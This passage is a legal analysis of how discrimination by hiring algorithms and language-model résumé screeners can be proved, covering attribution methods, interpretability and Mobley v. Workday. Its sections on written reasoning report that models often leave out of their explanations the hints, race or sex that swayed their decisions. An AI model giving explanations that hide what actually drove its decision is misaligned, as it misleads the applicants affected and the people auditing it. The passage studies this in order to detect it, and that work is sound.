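Courts have not always left it to the plaintiff to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists. In *Lorillard*, the Fourth Circuit required an employer to show that it had no acceptable alternative with a smaller racial impact. The Supreme Court described a separate third step in passing in *Albemarle*, and Congress adopted it in 1991, but some courts still ask employers about alternatives at the second step. In *Bradley v. Pizzaco of Nebraska* (1993), a pizza company required its drivers to be clean-shaven, which excluded many Black men with a skin condition that makes shaving difficult or impossible. The company lost because it could easily have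 allowed medical exceptions, as Black et al. recount.

They want courts to build on these cases and treat a reasonable search as part of business necessity. An employer would have to collect or estimate applicants' race and sex for testing, compare candidate models, and record why it stopped looking. They would expect it to make any change that pays for itself and to spend more when the disparity is larger. HUD considered a similar burden in housing but put the third step on plaintiffs, reasoning that neither side would then have to prove a negative. A duty to search mostly avoids that problem, since an employer can prove what it did.

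The records of a search can also help a plaintiff. If the company trained a fairer model of equal accuracy and never used it, she can argue that it knew of an alternative and refused it. Judges should be careful with that inference, because a company acting in good faith will often reject a model that later turns out to be fairer than the one it chose. In the income experiment, the model with the smallest disparity when the researchers chose it also had the smallest disparity on new data in only 30 to 73 percent of trials, depending on the kind of model.

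The case of Upstart, a lender, shows how hard it can be for an outsider to search for a less discriminatory model even when the company cooperates. Upstart agreed to let an independent monitor examine its lending model, and the monitor found that the model approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate than white applicants. The monitor then tried every subset of the model's inputs, adjusted its training settings, and found several less discriminatory models whose performance fell within the margin of error of Upstart's own measure. Upstart replied that switching would reduce its models' accuracy too much, and it refused to use the monitor's method. The work took most of two years, during which Upstart replaced the model under review. It ended in an impasse over how to decide whether two models perform equally well, with no judge to settle the question.

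Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, propose a way for a plaintiff to show that a better model exists without building it:

1. She obtains data for testing, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of how large the employer's model and its training set are.
2. Her expert trains several small models that put different weight on equal selection rates, and plots each one's error against its disparity.
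3. The expert fits a curve to the best of them. The curve, which the authors derived mathematically, shows the lowest error a model can achieve at each level of disparity. It has seven unknown constants.
4. The expert enters the size of the employer's model and training set, and the curve shifts to show what a model on that scale could achieve. If the employer's model has much more disparity than the curve requires at the same error, a better one was within reach.

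Seven small models could be enough in principle, one for each constant. The researchers trained hundreds for their test, which used 10,000 invented records with 20 inputs each, and found that several curves fitted the results. They have not shown that the method works on real applicants. Title VII also requires a finding that the employer "refuses to adopt" the alternative, and a court might hesitate to find this about a model that nobody has built. The researchers suggest that such evidence could at least support a request for more of the employer's data.

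### What lenders do

US lenders have tested their models for discrimination for decades. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews about this testing with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors from dozens of organizations. Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a team responsible for the testing.

Most interviewees said their firm mainly removed one input at a time and retrained the model. This method would expose the stockroom's deduction immediately, but it fails when two inputs contain the same information. A few firms trained thousands of candidate models and picked the fairest of those that performed within 1 or 2 percent of the best.

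Business-side executives generally decided how much performance to give up, and some firms would give up none. One interviewee recalled modelers who treated a difference of 0.000001 in an accuracy measure as meaningful. A firm like that would not accept 503 in place of 510. Another interviewee objected that lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5 or 5 percent before retraining it, yet refuse a similar loss to reduce a disparity. A judge could make the same comparison with the stockroom's records. If they show that the company ignored a two-point decline in the formula's success rate last year, the company will struggle to argue that a one-point decline is unacceptable now.

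Lenders did this work mainly because regulators inspected them, and they worried less about private lawsuits. Employers face no such inspections, since the EEOC mostly waits for complaints. The sample left out smaller lenders. The interviews also took place before the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from the regulation that implements the credit statute, so lenders may now do less of this work.

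### Choosing a model because of its results

Suppose the stockroom company compares the two formulas, sees that one passes 340 women and the other 280, and chooses the first for that reason. Sixty fewer men get interviews, and a man who lost his interview this way could sue for disparate treatment.

He would have a serious argument, because the company's choice seems to meet *Feeney*'s test for a discriminatory purpose, and the Office of Legal Counsel takes the same view of neutral changes made to alter a racial balance. In the *Harvard* case, the Supreme Court warned universities against doing indirectly what they may not do directly. Repeated searching strengthens the argument, because a company that trains enough models and checks the women's pass rate each time can reach almost any rate it wants without giving a model anyone's sex. Some lenders also worry about repeated testing. A lawyer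 interviewed by Black and colleagues described software that let modelers check a model for bias without seeing anyone's race. The firm limited how often they could use it, because someone who ran it 150 times could work out much of the hidden information. Other firms kept modelers from seeing the test results at all. An engineer at one of them complained that the modelers would learn only that they had to change the model, not how.

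Black, Koepke and colleagues answer that the *Harvard* decision concerned the use of race to decide about individuals. A developer who compares two finished models does not decide about any applicant based on race, and the law has long allowed people to pursue equality by neutral means. They add that the decision interpreted the Constitution, which does not directly bind private companies. This point is weak because Harvard University is also private, and the Court applied the constitutional standard to it through a statute that covers recipients of federal money. Their better argument is that Title VII makes an employer liable for refusing a less discriminatory alternative, and an employer cannot obey that rule without looking at how each option affects each group.

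The company's position is strongest when the models are equally accurate. If two runs of the same training procedure differ only by chance, neither list of successful applicants is more neutral than the other, and a man who would have passed under the other model has lost nothing he was entitled to. The company's position is weaker when it gives up seven good workers to get the result. Even then, the third step may require the change if a judge would call the two formulas comparably effective, so the dispute over what "comparably effective" means also affects whether the company can defend itself against the men's claims.

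How the developers use data on sex also matters. Black et al. think that using it to test finished models should not count as disparate treatment. They distinguish this from training a model to equalize the pass rates, which often requires giving the training procedure each person's sex and raises questions that courts have not settled. Some lenders' lawyers drew a similar line and approved searches that used demographic data only to compare models after training.

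Because of *Ricci*, the company is much safer if it picks its formula before this year's applications arrive. It is safer still if its reason for dropping the deduction is that 26 past hires are too few to show that gaps matter, since that reason would apply equally if every applicant with a gap were a man.

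## Learned models whose weights cannot be read as reasons

Suppose the stockroom company replaces its formula with a large language model that reads every résumé. The company pays a provider for access, writes a prompt describing the job, and asks for a score between 0 and 1. Our applicant scores 0.53 again and gets the same email. A complete log would now include the model itself, which consists of billions of numbers. None of them is labeled "gap," so nobody can look up how much her career gap lowered her score.

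### What the stored weights reveal

To score a résumé, a language model turns each token into a list of thousands of numbers and sends the lists through dozens of layers. Each layer multiplies them by stored weights and mixes in information from other tokens. The last layer produces the probabilities from which the model writes its score. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models Gao and colleagues tested on hiring, has about eight billion weights, and a person could not learn how the model treats career gaps by reading them.

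In one sense the weights are the whole rule, because anyone with the right software can use them to compute any applicant's score. But a court needs to be able to state which facts count, in which direction and by how much. The stockroom formula could be used to compute scores and could also be stated in this way. A language model's scoring of gaps also need not be consistent. It might deduct nothing for a gap in a résumé with twelve years of experience but deduct points for the same gap in a résumé with seven, so there may be no single deduction to find.

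| Test | Stockroom formula | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Compare men's and women's pass rates | Count the passes in the log | Works the same way |
| Replay her application | 0.53 every time | Works if someone still has the same model, but may need many runs |
| Change her name or pronouns | Nothing changes, because the formula never receives them | Works |
| Take away her career gap | Change one field | Requires rewriting the résumé |
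| Name the factor that hurt her | Read it off the weights | Requires a guess, then a test |
| List the facts the system used | Three | Potentially every word, and the order of the words |

Removing the gap is difficult because the expert has to change the job dates around it. Extending the applicant's earlier job until it meets the next one adds experience. Moving that job later keeps her experience at seven years but opens a new gap after she left school. As with changes of name, it is best to test several versions and report what each one changed.

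The expert can still learn a lot this way. Suppose the model passes 400 men and 280 women, as the formula did, and the expert closes the gaps in all 500 résumés that have one and reruns the model. If 150 more people pass and the women's rate rises to match the men's, that is good evidence for the first step of a disparate impact claim. The expert doesn't have to interpret any weights to get this evidence, but does have to suspect beforehand that résumé gaps matter.

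### Where the argument for easier proof breaks

Kleinberg and colleagues argued that algorithms should make discrimination easier to prove, largely because an employer that trains a screener has to choose an outcome to predict, a set of past workers and a list of inputs. They called being able to ask whether the chosen outcome was appropriate a "luxury". The stockroom company made none of these choices. A developer trained the model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, and then to give answers people wanted, and nobody defined a good stockroom worker at any stage.

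Developers seldom release a model's training text, even when they publish its weights. The research institute AI2 is an exception. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes AI2's OLMo models as fully open, with the data, code and weights available to everyone. A plaintiff rejected by an OLMo model could therefore get the training data, but it would be a vast collection of text with no column for job performance.

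This rules out several tests that worked on a purpose-built screener. An outsider cannot train a rival version on the same data and see whether it predicts better. An expert cannot add sex to the training data and retrain the model, which is how a court could tell Firm A, where a gap was only a sign of sex, from Firm B. The expert can still calculate the total gap in average scores but cannot use the formula that divides it into four parts, because three of the parts involve the outcome the designer chose to predict.

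The employer also loses the accuracy figure that comes with training a model on past workers. If the plaintiff shows a disparity, the company will have to run a separate study to prove that the model's scores relate to the job. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) tests models against a public dataset that labels résumés as fitting or not fitting a job description, but those labels do not show how anyone performed once hired. Some vendors build models specifically for hiring, and *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compares one of these with several general-purpose models on accuracy and bias. An employer that bought a general-purpose model without making its own comparison could have trouble explaining why.

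The company still picked the model, wrote the prompt, set the pass mark and decided how much testing to do, and its emails about those decisions are ordinary evidence of purpose. If it also trained the model further on its own past hires, it is the trainer for that stage, and the data it used can be turned over to the plaintiff.

### Testing outputs, and how far it goes

Kleinberg and colleagues agreed that nobody can read these systems, but argued that an investigator doesn't have to, because examining the data given to the algorithm and probing its outputs is enough. With a general-purpose model, examining the data is mostly no longer possible. Probing the outputs still is, and that matters more to a rejected applicant. Her lawsuit concerns one decision, or at most a log of 2,000, and an expert can rerun every one of them with the employer's own prompt.

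*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* tests models this way, signaling a candidate's group through either the name or an explicit line at the top of the résumé. But such a test can reveal only the effects of what the expert chose to vary. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied a model that wrote out its reasoning about candidates for an information technology job. Sentences calling a candidate overqualified were among those that pushed it most strongly toward rejection. Sentences noting something unrelated to the job, such as that the candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish, also often pushed it toward rejection. That could matter a great deal to a claim of national-origin discrimination, and an expert who only swapped names would not have found it.

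A test that finds no changed decisions is also weaker evidence than it seems. If an expert edits 300 résumés and no decision changes, the true rate of changes could still be as high as 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of résumés tested. At a rate of 1 percent, up to ten of 1,000 women could lose interviews. The calculation covers only résumés and prompts like the ones tested, and the models that Karvonen and Marks studied showed much more bias once the prompt described a real company.

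The two researchers, who had full control of the prompt, also tried to find the cause of the gap. They suspected language about diversity, because one of the companies was Meta, whose description of its culture mentions "people from all backgrounds." This was a reasonable hypothesis, but when they removed that language, the gap stayed about the same size in the three commercial models they checked.

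An expert who has the employer's own prompt can measure any bias it produces without knowing the cause. Even with the prompt, the expert cannot prove that the list of factors that influenced the score is complete.

### Feature attributions

Software can assign each input a share of the credit or blame for a score, and an employer could offer the result as its explanation. A common method uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. The method starts from the average score of a comparison group, switches the inputs one at a time to the applicant's values, and records how much each switch changes the score. Because the order of switching can matter, it averages these changes over all orders.

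The stockroom formula is simple enough for the order not to matter, so the share for her gap is

−0.10 × (1 − share of the comparison group with a long gap)

The result depends on the comparison group:

| Compared with | Share with a long gap | Blame assigned to her gap | Her score with that amount added back |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 25% | −0.075 | 0.605 |
| Men | 10% | −0.090 | 0.620 |
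| Women | 40% | −0.060 | 0.590 |

All three values are correct. Without the gap she would have scored 0.63, above the 0.60 pass mark, so the gap is why she missed the interview. The employer would prefer the last of the three values, because adding 0.060 to her score leaves it below the pass mark and makes it look as though she would have been rejected anyway. A Shapley value measures how her gap separates her from a typical member of some group, whereas the but-for test depends on what would have happened to her without the gap.

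Shapley values can also attribute part of a lower score to an input that made no difference on its own. One example is the model that subtracts 0.10 once if either or both of two inputs indicate a long gap. When both do, each input gets −0.05 compared with someone for whom neither does, yet changing either one alone leaves the score unchanged.

Attribution scores can even assign part of a deduction to an input the system never receives. One version of the method estimates unknown inputs from what is already known about the person. With nothing known about the applicant, the expected deduction is 0.025, since a quarter of applicants have a gap. It rises to 0.040 given that she is a woman, and to 0.10 given that she has a gap, whatever her sex. If the method adds sex first, sex gets −0.015, and if it adds the gap first, sex gets nothing, so the average is −0.0075. The formula has no field for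 sex, and an expert who reported this score without explaining it could badly mislead a jury.

With a language model, the expert has more of these choices to make. The inputs could be single words, lines or whole sections of the résumé, and the expert has to decide what to put in place of the missing text. The answer is also hard to check, because nobody knows the true contribution of each fact. *LIBERTy* (2026) builds artificial data from a diagram of causes that its designers drew, so the causes are known. In its résumé-screening task, sex affects the applicant's rating only through things like education and work experience, and the benchmark compares an explanation method's answers with what happens when one of the causes changes. A method's success on these invented applicants would not settle whether the effect of a real woman's career gap should be attributed to her sex.

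*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason for caution. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity, because the standard analysis didn't correct for the number of comparisons it made. Méloux and colleagues report that feature attribution and several other methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of neural networks whose weights are random. They want researchers to treat each explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against alternatives. An expert witness could do this by running the same method on an untrained network of the same design. If the method also identifies career gaps as important to the untrained network, its explanation is not evidence that the trained model relied on them.

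The other side can repeat the calculation behind an attribution, which is an advantage over a manager's testimony. Nobody can check a manager's statement that the gap "counted a little," but the manager is at least trying to answer the court's question.

### The model's written reasoning

A language model can also write out reasons. Suppose the company's prompt asks for a short assessment before the score, and the log for our applicant includes the sentence "Relevant experience, but the fourteen-month break raises doubts about reliability." That is a clearer reason than a score of 0.53, and an employer could offer it at the second step of *McDonnell Douglas*. But the sentence may have had nothing to do with the score, an issue researchers call faithfulness.

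Researchers usually use hints to test whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint in the prompt that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

Young describes two studies. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that features such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert swayed models without being mentioned in their explanations. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning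 that included it, so detail is not a sign that an explanation is faithful.

Young then tested the six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

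Reasoning models produce two texts, a long one in which they work through the problem and a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the two in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the answer:

| Hint mentioned in the working | Hint mentioned in the answer | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 0.5% |
| No | No | 11.8% |

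An employer that keeps only the short answer therefore discards most of the useful evidence. This measure is lenient, though, because it relies on keywords, and a text can mention a hint without stating that the hint determined the answer.

The results from hiring are much worse. Karvonen and Marks looked at cases where models favored candidates of one race or sex, and searched the written justifications, first by keyword and then by having another model read them. They found no mention of race or sex. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, a reasoning model, in a test where it chose Black and female candidates for interviews at rates 10 to 11 percentage points higher than white and male candidates. Changing only the demographic signal flipped the decision for 63 résumés, and the model's reasoning did not mention the signal in any of them.

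Karvonen and Marks suggest that this happens because screening a résumé does not require working anything out. A model may need its written steps to solve a hard problem, but almost any résumé contains a respectable reason to accept or reject the applicant. The kind of influence also seems to matter. In a study Young cites, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time. So how often a model's reasoning acknowledges planted hints is a poor guide to how often it would disclose the influence of an applicant's name.

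Asking a model for reasons can also change its decision. With Meta's details in the prompt, three commercial models favored Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points when they had to answer only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the prompt asked for reasoning first, but it returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10 percent. If the stockroom company's prompt asked only for a score, an expert cannot recover the missing explanation by asking the model for reasons later, because the new prompt might produce a different score.

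Written reasoning is still useful when an expert compares many samples of it. *Thought Branches* ran the model repeatedly on the same résumés under different names and grouped the sentences it wrote into 16 types. Sentence types that pushed toward a particular decision appeared at different rates for Black women and white men, in line with the bias in the decisions, though the correlation was modest (0.25). Reasoning that never mentions race can therefore differ systematically by race, and an expert could not see this from a single applicant's log entry.

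All this resembles what Nisbett and Wilson found in shoppers who favored the stockings on the far right and never mentioned position. Anthropic's research on how its models work points to a similar division inside them. The company's page for this research, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, lists an October 2025 finding that language models can introspect on some of their internal states. According to RSS Parrot, which relays the page's feed, a July 2026 paper found that Claude can report on a small set of its internal representations, while a much larger volume of processing goes on automatically.

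Neither a human witness nor a model is better evidence in every respect. A manager testifies under oath, but may have something to hide and usually explains the decision long after making it. A model that reasons before it scores writes its explanation at the time, and an expert can test it. If the model cites a break in an applicant's employment, the expert can remove the break and see whether the score changes. If the model still rejects her and now cites her lack of supervisory experience, the first explanation was not the reason.

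Proving that the model's explanation was inaccurate may not prove pretext, because the employer may sincerely have believed it, and the honest-belief rule protects sincere mistakes. The plaintiff has a stronger argument if the company knew that such explanations are unreliable and relied on them anyway. A log entry such as "likely to leave soon to have children" would be powerful evidence, but courts should infer almost nothing from the absence of such a sentence.

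### Looking inside the model

Karvonen and Marks used an interpretability method, which examines a network's internal workings, to find and reduce the bias that the written reasons omitted.

They ran invented scenarios through a model, some describing Black people and some describing white people, and averaged the numbers inside each layer for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, a line along which the model's internal state moves as the text suggests one race or the other. They found a direction for sex in the same way. Then they changed the model's state as it read each résumé:

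v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

v is the model's internal state at some point, u is the direction, v·u is how far the state lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If scenarios about one group average 2 and those about the other average 6, a résumé at 5.5 moves to 4, as does every other résumé, and nothing changes in any other direction.

The edit cut the gap in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1. The models scored 0.1 to 3.7 points lower on a general knowledge test. In settings with no bias to remove, the share of candidates they accepted changed by at most 1.8 points. The effect is similar to that of the remedy Prince and Schwarcz proposed for simpler models.

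An expert could use the edit as evidence. Suppose the model rejects a Black applicant but passes the same résumé once the direction for race is set to neutral. This is a but-for test carried out inside the model, and unlike changing the applicant's name, it also covers the college, the neighborhood and anything else in the résumé that suggests race. The edit's side effects might also flip the decision for a borderline applicant, so the expert should make edits of the same size in unrelated directions and count how often those flip it.

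The edit requires access to the model's weights, and Karvonen and Marks made it only on open-weight models. An employer that uses a hosted model does not have the weights, so it cannot hand them over.

A difference inside the model does not by itself prove discrimination. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found an internal direction for expertise and showed that shifting a model along that direction changed whom it hired. Signals that influence hiring differed between demographic groups, but hiring rates did not differ significantly. A plaintiff who proved only that the signals differed would still have to show that the difference affected her result, just as she would if she had proved only that an interviewer noticed she was a woman.

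Directions are averages over many examples. Several recent studies suggest that researchers may be able to read a model in smaller units, its neurons. A neuron combines its inputs and, depending on the result, adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal state. For years most researchers thought neurons mixed unrelated ideas too thoroughly to be worth reading one at a time.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was mostly a mistake. Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative responses separately and estimated that, in one open model, about 90 percent of these responses have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. Cammarata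 calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

In the companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Given only the description, another model distinguished a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, but the agents also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token sample.

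Other research supports this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced a model's computations directly through its neurons, without first training a second model to translate them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They give the example of a neuron in a version of Llama-3.1-8B that adds "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems incoherent if judged by its triggers, but it contributes the same thing each time.

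If these findings hold up, an expert might be able to identify the factor by finding neurons that respond to breaks in employment, switching them off, and replaying the application. If the applicant's score rose from 0.53 to 0.61, the break was a but-for cause. The expert would not have to invent new dates for her jobs.

A similar method might help when an employer has trained a model further on its own past hires. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron in a modified model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviors that the extra training had introduced. For the stockroom job, the comparison could show whether training on the company's hires had strengthened the model's reaction to, say, maternity leave.

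The number of neurons involved in a decision is a serious obstacle to explaining it. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model has to keep at each token for its predictions to stay almost as good. Across the Gemma 3 family, that number rose with model size from about 14,000 to about 286,000, though it fell as a share of the model's neurons. At the upper figure, a 600-token résumé would involve about 170 million neuron responses. Even if every response had an accurate label, somebody would have to summarize them for a judge, and the summary could mislead.

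In March 2025, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reported that it took a few hours of human effort to understand what its tracing tools showed, even for prompts of only tens of words. AI agents now do part of that work. However, the newest results come from open-weight models, and *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether they apply to models with unpublished designs. Employers who use a hosted model are often using one with an unpublished design.

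Interpretability can in one way give a court better evidence than a manager can, because an expert can suppress a model's representation of race and run the decision again, which is impossible with a person. But a manager can give reasons that a jury understands, even if they are wrong. For now, interpretability would probably be most convincing in court as support for a test on the outputs, with the edited résumé and the edited model giving the same answer. Whether a judge would admit the method depends on the rules for expert evidence.

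### Whether intent and causation still work

The lawyer Yavar Bathaee argued in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018) that two of the most common tests in American law, intent and causation, would fail when applied to learned models. Those tests rely on evidence about people, such as emails and cross-examination. A learned model has no intent, and its designers may be unable to foresee what it will do, so its conduct reveals little about what they intended.

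Bathaee distinguishes two kinds of black box. With a strong black box, nobody can find out, even by experimenting, how the system reached a decision, which facts decided it, or which mattered most. With a weak black box, experiments can roughly rank the facts by importance.

Bathaee gives the example of a judge who sentences defendants with the help of a system trained on past sentences. If past judges were harsher on Black defendants, the system may learn to rely on zip codes that correlate with race. A defendant who brings a constitutional claim has to prove discriminatory intent under *Washington v. Davis* (1976), but the judge only followed a recommendation, and the system has no intent. Bathaee adds that because claimants need evidence of intent at the outset, most such cases would end before an expert could examine the system.

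The argument about causation is the weaker half when applied to Title VII. Much of it concerns foreseeability, and "because of" sex does not depend on what the employer could foresee, although foreseeability can matter under *Staub*'s proximate-cause test. The language model in the stockroom is also not a strong black box, since an expert can edit the résumé and see how the score changes. Bathaee accepts that such experiments can supply the evidence if somebody has kept a snapshot of the system as it was at the time. Bathaee also objects that a ranking of facts might show that zip codes matter in general without showing that one decided a particular case, but rerunning that person's own case with a different zip code answers this objection. If the provider retires the model and keeps no copy, the argument is right about the stockroom, because nobody can run these experiments.

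The argument about intent has more force. If the model marks down women and nobody at the company knows it, a court looking for *Feeney*'s "because of" will find no one who had that purpose. Gervais and Nay (2026) reply in *The Phantom Agent* that this is a problem only if legal intent describes a mental state. They argue that courts in contract, tort, corporate and criminal law have always used intent to allocate blame and manage risk, and routinely infer it or attribute it to a party that may not have had it.

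That is a fair description of much of the law, but it gives a Title VII plaintiff little help. When courts attribute intent to a company, they usually begin with an employee who had it. To find intent here, a court would have to attribute to the stockroom company a purpose that nobody there had. *Feeney* rejected a less ambitious argument when it held that foreseeing a result is not the same as intending it.

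Bathaee also compares the model with a somewhat idealized human, since witnesses often guess at their own motives. Less evidence of intent is lost than the article implies, because the emails about why the company bought the system and what it wanted the prompt to achieve still exist.

The effect of the missing intent depends on the kind of claim. The stockroom applicant can bring a disparate impact claim, which does not require proof of intent. The defendant in Bathaee's example cannot, because *Davis* held that a disparate impact alone does not violate the Constitution. An unreadable model therefore protects its users most in cases like his.

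Bathaee rejects two broad solutions: transparency rules, because they might ban useful systems and keep small companies out of the market, and strict liability, meaning liability without fault, because it cannot encourage precautions against harms nobody can predict. Bathaee proposes a sliding scale instead. When a system only assists a person, that person's intent should matter most. When it acts on its own, the plaintiff should have less to prove, and poor design, weak limits and careless monitoring should count heavily against the company.

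Under that approach, it would matter a lot whether anyone at the stockroom company read the applicant's file before rejecting her. A company that let the model send rejections by itself, had never compared men's and women's scores, and used a two-line prompt would be in a very weak position. This makes good sense because it gives a company reason to test a system it cannot read. But under *Ames* the plaintiff keeps the burden of persuasion, so an American court could not openly lower it because a machine made the decision. The court could treat the lack of testing as circumstantial evidence, which *Aikens* already allows, and leave a jury to decide how much it reveals about the company's motives.

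## Obtaining the record, and what follows when it is missing or unintelligible

An expert needs the employer's records to replay the stockroom application, whether unchanged or with one fact altered. Much of *Mobley v. Workday*, the leading American case on hiring software, has become a dispute over who holds such records and who may see them.

### One applicant, one vendor and more than 100 rejections

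Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that take applications through Workday, a personnel software vendor, and that every company rejected him. He applied for a customer service job at Unum at 12:55 one morning and was rejected within the hour. Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job whose requirements, he says, matched the contract work he was already doing there. He sued Workday rather than the employers in February 2023.

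The case now concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in a résumé with those in a job posting and reports the match as "strong," "good," "fair" or "low." Spotlight measures how well an application fits a job's requirements, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. Workday acquired Spotlight and Fetch in 2024 when it bought HiredScore. Each employer chooses whether to turn the features on.

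Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him rewrite it. The EEOC (2024) then filed a brief on his side. On July 12, Lin (2024) explained in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* that the main question was whether a software vendor can be liable at all. The statutes on race, age and disability discrimination define "employer" to include an employer's agent, and an employer cannot escape liability by handing a traditional function, such as hiring, to someone else. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers handed this function to Workday by using software that recommended some candidates and rejected others.

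Lin compared a program that only applies the employer's own criteria to a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort people by age. On this reasoning, if the stockroom company wrote its own formula and a vendor merely hosted it, the vendor would not be the company's agent.

| Claim or theory | Result in July 2024 |
|---|---|
| Workday acted as the employers' agent | Accepted as plausible |
| Workday is an employment agency | Rejected |
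| Disparate impact by race, age and disability | Went ahead |
| Intentional discrimination by race and age | Dismissed |
| Aiding and abetting discrimination under California law | Dismissed, with leave to amend |

Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* notes that the judge, having accepted the agency theory, did not need to decide whether Workday was also an "indirect employer." The intentional discrimination claims failed because Mobley had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday intended employers to use its tools to discriminate.

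Mobley had no log when he wrote his complaint. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, the judge inferred that software might be rejecting him for reasons other than his qualifications. She relied on the number, variety and timing of the rejections and on his allegation that Workday had trained its systems on biased data. A log would show directly whether a program or a person rejected him at one in the morning.

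### The age collective

In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley to invite other applicants to join his age claim. Its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020, and whom Workday's AI did not recommend. Unlike a class action, a collective action includes only people who opt in.

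Workday objected that its customers use the features differently and that applicants' qualifications vary. Lin replied that the question of whether the system disadvantages older applicants has the same answer for all of them. She applied a lenient standard because the only consequence at this stage was that people would receive notice of the lawsuit. Workday also said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, so the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin did not accept the scale of the alleged discrimination as a reason to deny notice.

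Nobody yet knew who belonged to the collective. The judge left the parties to settle whether "good" or "fair" counted as a recommendation. That August, the court's *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025) set out three stages:

1. Applicants list the employers they applied to through Workday.
2. An outside administrator checks those names against Workday's list of employers that used the AI features.
3. The parties ask each of those employers how the software rated each person who has joined.

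The plaintiffs must ultimately prove that the software did not recommend them. Most of that evidence belongs to employers who are not parties to the case.

### The rulings of March and June 2026

By early 2026 Mobley had three co-plaintiffs and new claims of sex discrimination. On March 6 Judge Lin rejected Workday's argument that the age statute does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. The federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have both ruled that applicants cannot bring such claims, so Bussing is too quick to conclude, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, that the argument was bound to fail because so many courts and regulations have gone the other way. Workday could raise it again on appeal.

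The judge also dismissed two sets of claims but let the plaintiffs try again. One plaintiff, who has cancer and asthma, had not explained how hiring software could detect either. Her new complaint alleged that the tools detect signs of illness such as interruptions in employment and medical leave, according to HR Dive (2026). Like the stockroom's career gap, these interruptions may be a proxy, in this case for disability.

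On June 22 the judge let the new disability allegations stand. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she decided only that the plaintiffs had permission to add them, not that they were true. She also let people who live outside California pursue claims under the state's employment discrimination law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. She struck out a new theory that Workday was liable as an employer for using the tools on its own job applicants, because the plaintiffs had not asked to add it.

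### What the plaintiffs asked for and what they got

Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party demand documents in the other side's "possession, custody, or control." The plaintiffs wanted the results of Workday's own bias tests, with the code and data behind them, and the records of people who had applied to its customers. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on May 29, 2026.

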